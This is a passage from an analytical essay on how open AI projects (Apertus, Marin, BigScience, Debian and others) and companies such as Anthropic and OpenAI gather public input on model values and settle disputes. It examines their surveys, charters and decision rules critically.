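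Some of these principles are political opinions. Under Article 7, the model should prefer consensus to winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions to central ones, and careful steps to "abrupt or radical shifts". These are familiar Swiss traditions, but someone who thinks their country needs rapid change would reasonably object to a chatbot that favours gradual reform. The preference also fits poorly with the charter's rule against privileging one culture over another, especially in a model trained on more than 1,000 languages.

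Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the charter as the project team's work and don't name its drafters. Their statement of contributions has headings for areas such as training data and evaluation, but none for the charter. In his May 2026 slides, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag objects that a few people decide how AI models behave "behind closed doors", and describes the charter as reflecting "our current view". Apertus is less secretive because anyone can read its charter, but its own team still decided what to put in it.

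### What the residents' survey measured

The team surveyed Swiss residents about the charter through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. It showed people the full text of each article and asked how far chatbots should follow it, from "always" to "always not". Among non-neutral answers, agreement ranged from 92.6 per cent for the limits on professional advice to 99.4 per cent for the two articles on accuracy and reasoning. Support for preventing harm was the firmest, with 91.3 per cent answering "always" or "definitely yes".

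The numbers have small inconsistencies. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report a sample of 163 people and write that they used the roughly 88 per cent who passed an attention check, which would leave about 143. But some answers have a share of 0.5 per cent, which is less than one person out of 143 (0.7 per cent). The percentages fit a group of about 185, so perhaps 185 people answered, 163 passed, and the table includes everyone. The team also gives the average agreement as 97.3 per cent, but the 11 rates in its table average 96.4. Neither problem changes the overall result.

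A bigger problem is that the questions were easy to agree with, since few people would oppose accuracy or courtesy in principle. Each article contained three to nine clauses, and residents could not reject a single clause, such as the preference for gradual change in Article 7, without rejecting the whole article. The survey also didn't ask people to choose between competing policies, such as whether a chatbot should answer a risky medical question with a warning or decline it. When residents ranked the articles by importance, they put knowledge and reasoning first and placed collective decision-making and resolving value conflicts, which matter most for contested topics, among the lowest.

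Hernández-Cano and colleagues concluded that the charter "captures shared Swiss values". The survey is decent evidence that few participants found the articles offensive, but the sample was small, and people who sign up for research studies aren't representative of the country. The team was testing articles it had already written and reports no change as a result, so the survey did not demonstrably influence the charter.

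The team planned to open the charter to wider participation later. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for national models, using Denmark as an example. Drawing on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, it asks designers to state whether citizens are only being consulted or have binding power. Each provision would also be marked as settled, contested or left open. If a disagreement about values persisted after informed discussion and divided identifiable groups, the minority's wording would appear beside the majority's. The Swiss charter's clause on gradual change would be an obvious candidate for this treatment.

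In Beltoft and colleagues' simulations, the process stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as well-intentioned people held three-quarters of the seats on the deciding body. This condition is demanding, and the result depends on how the researchers programmed the simulated citizens. Someone would also have to choose the first body's members, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can have a democratic mandate to do so before the process exists.

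### How other models interpreted the charter

The Apertus team used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of people to judge answers against the charter. Qwen picked out controversial questions and then scored possible answers from 1 to 9. To account for uncertainty in the scoring, the team weighted each possible score by the probability Qwen gave it, so an answer with a 60 per cent probability of 8 and a 40 per cent probability of 7 got 7.6. The team then trained Apertus to favour answers with higher scores.

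The charter's effect therefore depended partly on how Qwen applied words such as "neutral". Even deciding which questions were controversial was difficult. Qwen's labels matched 73 per cent of 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities, and the volunteers themselves agreed unanimously on only 52 per cent of the items.

For Apertus 1.5, the team added a short final stage of training on the charter, using 8,354 questions chosen because they involved safety and values. Apertus answered each question, and a newer Qwen model wrote advice on how the answer could follow the charter more closely. The team then calculated how likely Apertus would have been to write each part of its answer if it had seen that advice, and trained it towards those probabilities without the advice.

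Xu and colleagues also tried letting Apertus criticise its own answers. This version followed the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2 per cent against 67.4 per cent for Qwen's advice, but it lowered mathematics performance by about 3 per cent, and the team chose Qwen. They left the charter stage out of the larger model because in early tests it had damaged the model's other abilities, particularly mathematics. After the release, they traced the damage to a mismatch in how the software split text into tokens. Once they fixed this, the stage improved the larger model's charter score by 2.4 per cent and caused little harm elsewhere.

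These unusually revealing disclosures show that the team gave up some adherence to the charter for better mathematics, and that a software error affected which model got the final stage. But nobody asked the residents who had approved the principles how much mathematical ability they would give up for them. Jaggi told CSCS that version 1.5 "incorporates feedback from the first release", but the announcement doesn't link any feedback to a change in the charter.

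### Who has the last word at Marin

Marin began at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. In *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, Kilaru and Hall (2025) call it an "open lab" that shares its experiments and training logs as well as the finished model. Marin invites anyone to try a new dataset, training method or test, and gives each experiment its own GitHub issue, a public discussion page.

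Outsiders can check Marin's predictions as well as its results. In spring 2026 the team started training a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. Before the run, it published a forecast that the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, would be 2.252. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the finished model's loss was lower. Because the forecast was public, the team could not quietly adjust it afterwards. The team was very open about this technical claim, but the forecast doesn't show who chose to spend the computing time on that model.

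Marin's public record is less clear about how it settles disagreements. Marin lists completed work, such as reproducing the fine-tuning of an earlier OLMo model, alongside open proposals. One open proposal, number 850, is a request for comments on "targeted cooldowns", which concern the last phase of training, when developers often switch to better data. The list doesn't show the proposal's outcome or who would decide it, so it provides no example of an outsider changing a contested decision.

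## How the cases compare with each other and with companies' public consultations

Like Marin, at least one other project has no public account of who would settle a disagreement. The table compares the main disputes as far as the surviving records allow.

| Dispute | Who could speak | Who decided, and how | Outcome | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI: publish GPT-NeoX-20B? | Anyone on its chat server | Members, by open discussion, though a hardware deal already required release | Published the weights | Stopped trying to build the largest open model |
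| EleutherAI: use pirated books in the Pile? | Anyone on the server | The dataset's makers | Kept the books | The host took them down after a complaint, but copies remained |
| BigScience: which personal details to remove? | All participants | Working groups, by consensus | Removed contact details and identifiers, kept names | Some details slipped through |
| BigScience: restrict uses of BLOOM? | All participants | Unclear, with no recorded vote | Forbade 13 uses | Others adopted similar licences, which are hard to enforce |
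| BigCode: train on whose code? | Participants, and programmers on GitHub | Two companies' committee, though owners could withdraw repositories | An opt-out rule | Later datasets added unlicensed code |
| Open Assistant: when to refuse? | Any volunteer could propose a change | Reviewers approved rules, and volunteers ranked replies | Warn and then answer, with some exceptions | The project closed within a year |
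| LAION: keep sexual images in LAION-5B? | Users could report entries | The dataset's makers | Tagged and kept them | Withdrew the dataset over abuse images, then released cleaned versions |
| Hugging Face: host GPT-4chan? | Anyone on the model's page | The company | Disabled access | Others published remakes |
| Eric Hartford: remove chatbots' refusals? | Commenters, after release | Hartford, by forking | Published "uncensored" models | Thousands more followed |
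| OSI: must open models include training data? | Working groups and a public forum | OSI, after the groups voted on components | Required information about the data | Critics disputed the count and the definition |
| Debian, 2025: must free models include training data? | Anyone on its mailing lists | Nobody, because the proposer withdrew | No ballot | Archive managers judge each case |
| Debian, 2026: allow AI-assisted contributions? | Anyone on its mailing lists | Developers, by ranked ballot | Neither endorsed nor banned them | A large minority still wants limits |
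| Te Hiku: release Māori recordings? | Elders and speakers it consulted | Te Hiku | Kept control of access | Others adopted its licence |
| Esethu: charge for isiXhosa data? | No recorded consultation of speakers | The dataset's makers | Fees for companies outside Africa | No reported income |
| Aya: which licence and content rules? | Volunteers and their coordinators | Cohere For AI, presumably | A permissive licence, no rules on refusals | Whoever trains a model decides what it refuses |
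| Ai2: loosen Dolma's licence? | Users of the dataset | Ai2's staff | Adopted an open licence | People with older copies got the new terms |
| Apertus: whose text, and which values? | Website owners and a sample of residents | Owners for their own sites, the team for the rest | Respected opt-outs, kept its charter | Continued both in version 1.5 |
| Marin: which experiments to run? | Anyone on GitHub | Unclear | No recorded case of an outsider changing a contested decision | Some proposals remain open |

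Most of these projects let a wide range of people give their views, but far fewer let ordinary participants decide a general rule. Debian's 2026 ballot and BigScience's argument over personal data are the clearest examples.

### Narrow questions and defaults

People settled a question more easily when it was narrow and they could see what would happen if they did nothing. BigScience's participants knew that any phone number they left alone would go into the training data. In 2026, Debian's developers could likewise predict what each option would do, which they could not do a year earlier, when the question about training data never reached a ballot.

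OSI is the main exception. Its question was as broad as Debian's in 2025, but OSI published an answer because its board had set a date. Critics continued to dispute that answer. Whether to host GPT-4chan was a much narrower question, yet Hugging Face changed its answer within days.

A default also gives one side an advantage. BigCode used permissively licensed code unless the owner objected, and Apertus treated websites similarly, whereas Te Hiku keeps its recordings private unless it approves a request. EleutherAI's promise to publish GPT-NeoX-20B worked against anyone with late doubts. LAION kept sexual images by default and let users filter them. This rule was clear and easy to apply, but it turned out badly. Debian's default in 2025 made it easier to put off a decision.

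Ai2's licence change fits the pattern, since the question was narrow and the old licence would otherwise have stayed in force. Open Assistant partly fits, because volunteers settled thousands of small questions about individual replies, but the broader question of how much warning is enough stayed vague. Aya, Esethu and Marin provide little evidence, because they left no detailed record of an argument among participants. The pattern may also look stronger than it is, since projects are more likely to write about disputes they settled.

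### Deadlines and control of the computers

At BigScience, the people with the computers gained influence as the deadline approached, because Hugging Face's resources often decided questions that participants had not settled by consensus. The company's position was strong partly because the training run didn't depend on most of the participants. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that far fewer people could have trained a multilingual model by filtering an existing web dataset. The ethics and data governance groups were there to make the project responsible and inclusive, so the run could go ahead even if they needed more time.

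BigCode was under similar pressure when it had to remove passwords and personal details from its code before model training could go ahead. Hughes and colleagues report that Hugging Face spent $39,000 on 1,399 crowd-workers in 35 countries to label examples for a detection program. The volunteers may well have agreed with this spending, but they couldn't have paid for it themselves.

The explanation fits the other cases less well. EleutherAI's hardware sponsor secured a promise of release a year before the model existed, so it didn't need a deadline to influence the decision. OSI's deadline strengthened its board, which wasn't paying for computers. LAION withdrew its dataset within a day because it believed the law required it to. Debian's resolutions have strict time limits, but the developers still make the decision.

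A deadline seems to help whoever can act without waiting for others. In a project that trains a large model, that is usually the organisation with the computers. For GPT-4chan, it was the company hosting the files. At Ai2, Apertus and Aya, the organisers had most of the power from the start, so a deadline couldn't give them much more. Hartford and Te Hiku already had what they needed to carry out their decisions. Open Assistant had no comparable deadline, but its founders could end the project by shutting down the servers.

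### Ratings and the people who write the rules

Thousands of people can take part in a rating system without any say over its rules. Open Assistant's volunteers ranked replies under guidelines that one reviewer could approve, and Aya's volunteers edited answers under guidelines from the organisers. The Swiss residents rated a charter that the Apertus team had already written. At OSI, the working groups voted on components, but a facilitator decided how to add up the votes and where to set the cutoff.

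Debian is the exception because its developers ranked the rules themselves, and any developer with enough seconders could add another option. Debian counts preferences in much the same way as Open Assistant's software, so voters' power depends less on the counting method than on what they vote on and who can add options.

BigScience falls somewhere in between. Native speakers set the cut-offs for filters that the data team had designed, so they had more influence than people who only judge single examples.

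Small groups also wrote the rules at LAION, Ai2, Te Hiku and Esethu, which didn't use ratings to set them, so ratings don't cause the concentration of power. But ratings can make it harder to notice, because a project can truthfully report that thousands of people contributed.

### Who can afford to leave

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes between leaving an organisation and complaining from within it, and argues that easy exit can weaken complaints because the people who care most may be the first to leave. Uncensored models fit this argument well. Hartford could make his own version without persuading the developers whose models' refusals he disliked, and they lost nothing when he did, so neither side had a reason to compromise.

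Karl Fogel's handbook describes the opposite effect, in which leaders compromise because they fear a split. Debian in 2026 is closer to this. It depends on volunteers to maintain its packages, so a threat to leave would have more force there, and Lucas Nussbaum wanted to accommodate the minority even after it had lost.

How easy it is to leave also depends on the decision in dispute. Fine-tuning can change a model's refusals, but a BigScience participant who wanted different training data could not have trained another 176-billion-parameter model alone. Open Assistant's supporters could copy its data but not its servers, and a developer who dislikes Te Hiku's terms can't copy recordings that Te Hiku hasn't shared. Anyone can build on the models from Ai2, Apertus and Marin, but that doesn't give them a say in what the institutes train next. OSI's critics can keep using the older definition,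 though they can't make OSI withdraw the new one.

Leaving doesn't help people who object to the use of their work or image, or to harm that other people cause. A novelist whose book was in the Pile, a programmer whose code trained StarCoder and a child in a LAION image don't benefit from choosing another model or forking one.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Companies have tried to find out what the public wants by asking a sample of people. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, worked with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to train a model on principles from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

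A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which it didn't track. The researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had produced poor data in pilots. Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool in which people vote on one another's short statements. Before adding their own, they had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

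The researchers started the list with 21 statements, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing principles. They also removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They rejected the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so. That was a reasonable basis for leaving it out of training, but it also meant that participants could influence only what the model wrote, not what Anthropic might build around it.

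Software then divided the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers ranked each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated share of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_g P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Suppose 90 per cent of the larger group and 82 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement. It scores 0.738, just above the effective cut-off of 0.723. If everyone in the larger group agrees but only 60 per cent of the smaller one does, the statement scores 0.6 and fails. Overall support is about the same in both cases, at 87 and 86 per cent, since the groups had 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, more than the reported sample, and Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

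*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring gave the smaller group some protection, but only because the software had identified it as a group. A minority spread across both groups, such as people with a particular disability, would have had no such protection. To make training more likely to work, the researchers also set the cut-off so that the public's list would have 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. The length of the company's document therefore determined how much of the public's advice they used.

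The researchers rewrote each principle as an instruction to choose the response that fitted it best. They then trained a model using Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges pairs of answers against written principles and learns from those judgements. They trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's principles, so any differences between the two models should come from the text of the principles.

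About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers then compared the models:

| Measure | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
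| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The public's model also showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It seems to have done slightly worse on harmlessness, although the published table labels that row "harmfulness", apparently by mistake, judging from the text. The 22-point gap means that people would prefer the better model about 53 per cent of the time, and it was only just statistically significant.

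The models also refused different things. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. The public's model refused political questions more often, so its answers resembled the opinions of every American political group slightly less than the other model's did. This may not be a failure, since people who want an impartial chatbot don't want it to repeat their opinions.

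The experiment is good evidence that a company can use public input to train a model without making it less capable, but weaker evidence that the model followed the public's principles. Huang and colleagues did not test this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that how far such models follow a particular principle had still not been investigated. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and they don't describe asking participants to approve the finished list. Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products, though it said in 2024 that it had added one principle from this research, on disability rights, for its Claude 3 models.

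### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI's 2023 call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI*, offered $100,000 each to about ten teams to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and address questions from a list OpenAI provided. OpenAI funded ten of nearly 1,000 applicants, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

According to VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?*, the teams had trouble recruiting people who were less used to the internet and finding agreement between polarised groups. They also found that public opinion could change from day to day. If opinions shift that quickly, a single survey may be a poor basis for a lasting rule. Rappler reports that one team, Collective Dialogues, found that people trusted a process more if it combined AI with human steps, such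 as a final vote on the policy.

According to a speech on the website of PDIS, a Taiwanese government office for digital innovation, 1,000 American survey participants set the agenda for an online forum in an assembly held with OpenAI. This may be an exception to the company's control of the agenda. Even if the speech is accurate, the participants chose what the forum would discuss, not what OpenAI would decide.

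### The 2025 survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared this document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

Each participant looked at between 5 and 20 requests that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the answer. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choice, without having read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time, most often on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience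 and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, so it can't be read as approval of the document itself. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the document's text.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns and tested whether new wording would bring its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed a concern that the automated method had missed, about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher couldn't read every response from a much larger group. OpenAI didn't show participants the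 final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their views in them.

The proposals then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both summarise the results:

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician, if it doesn't exploit people's characteristics to manipulate them | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
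| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Declined | Risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needed more research and product work |

OpenAI's caution about targeted political messages is easy to defend, because participants judged single answers and had no reason to consider what millions of such messages might do. Even so, the public's views led OpenAI to clarify what it already intended, but OpenAI postponed or did not adopt the proposals that would have allowed more. When it announced the results, OpenAI said that it was less likely to change the rules that carry the most authority.

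The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still barred erotica in most contexts. In a note, OpenAI said it was exploring how to allow it, but attributed the idea to requests from users and developers after the first version in May 2024. In the same document, OpenAI tells the model to respond supportively to indirect hints of suicide. The survey may have contributed to this instruction, though the passage doesn't mention it.

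### Newer exercises in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset based on the same survey. They wanted to record which answer people preferred and why. Participants had rated prepared criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After removing unclear entries, the team had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

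The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that contradict one another. To score an answer with it, the team adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the highest possible total. With $\bar r$ as a criterion's average rating and $n$ as the number of people who rated it, the weight is

$$\bar r \times n^{1/4}$$

One participant who strongly supports a criterion can count as much as 16 who mildly agree with another. A prepared criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average has a weight of 10. Nobody else saw the criteria that participants added, so each had only one rater, but a rating of 10 from that person also gives a weight of 10. If the ratings are equal, a prepared criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one that a participant added.

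A shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per request. On a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context and others wanted no religious commentary. The shorter version includes neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

In a follow-up study with 982 people, 297 of them new, participants preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking about 75 per cent of the time, so they predict a group's average preference better than an individual's. The researchers released the dataset as a tool for studying disagreement and said that the criteria don't represent OpenAI's position.

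Two months later, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explained how the company changes the Spec. Any employee may propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company says many changes have come from public feedback, but the public has no vote on them.

### Samples and volunteers

Sampling addresses a weakness of the volunteer projects, which drew on a narrow group of people. Nearly nine in ten of the Open Assistant volunteers who answered its survey were male. BigCode admitted only people with a professional research background, and about a third of its participants lived in the United States. A company can pay to recruit people who would never join a chat server about machine learning, but only if it doesn't screen them out. Anthropic's sample excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, and OpenAI's excluded people who couldn't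 read English, though both groups may be affected by the results.

Volunteer projects can also recruit more widely. BigScience contacted national libraries, advocacy groups and universities in different regions while it was still defining its goals. According to Akiki and colleagues, most people it approached agreed to a call. This outreach let some outsiders influence which questions the project asked as well as how it answered them. The participants still weren't representative, and most of those who answered the closing survey were computer scientists.

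The public had much less influence over the questions in the company exercises than volunteers had in the community projects. Participants in Anthropic's exercise could write their own statements, which gave them more freedom than the people who ranked OpenAI's prepared answers. But both companies consulted the public about how a model should behave, not about what data to train on, whether to publish the weights or what licence to use. Volunteers argued about all of these, sometimes for months, while a participant in Anthropic's exercise cast a few dozen votes.

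Community projects and companies differ less than they first appear to in who has the final say. OpenAI's staff could reject a popular proposal, but BigCode's steering committee could also overrule its volunteers, and Cohere For AI apparently chose Aya's licence itself. Debian is unusual because its developers' votes are binding, but the electorate is about 1,000 developers and excludes the software's millions of users.

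OpenAI also disclosed more about the result of its survey than Open Assistant did about its rules on refusals. OpenAI said it had turned down proposals that had public support, whereas Open Assistant left no public record of the changes volunteers suggested to its guidelines or of why reviewers rejected any.

However, people who disagree with the outcome have different options at OpenAI and Open Assistant. OpenAI has put the Model Spec in the public domain, so anyone may copy and rewrite it. Users can also change many of ChatGPT's default behaviours in their own conversations, but OpenAI sets some rules that they can't change. With Open Assistant, anyone with enough computing power can rewrite the guidelines and retrain the models to follow them.
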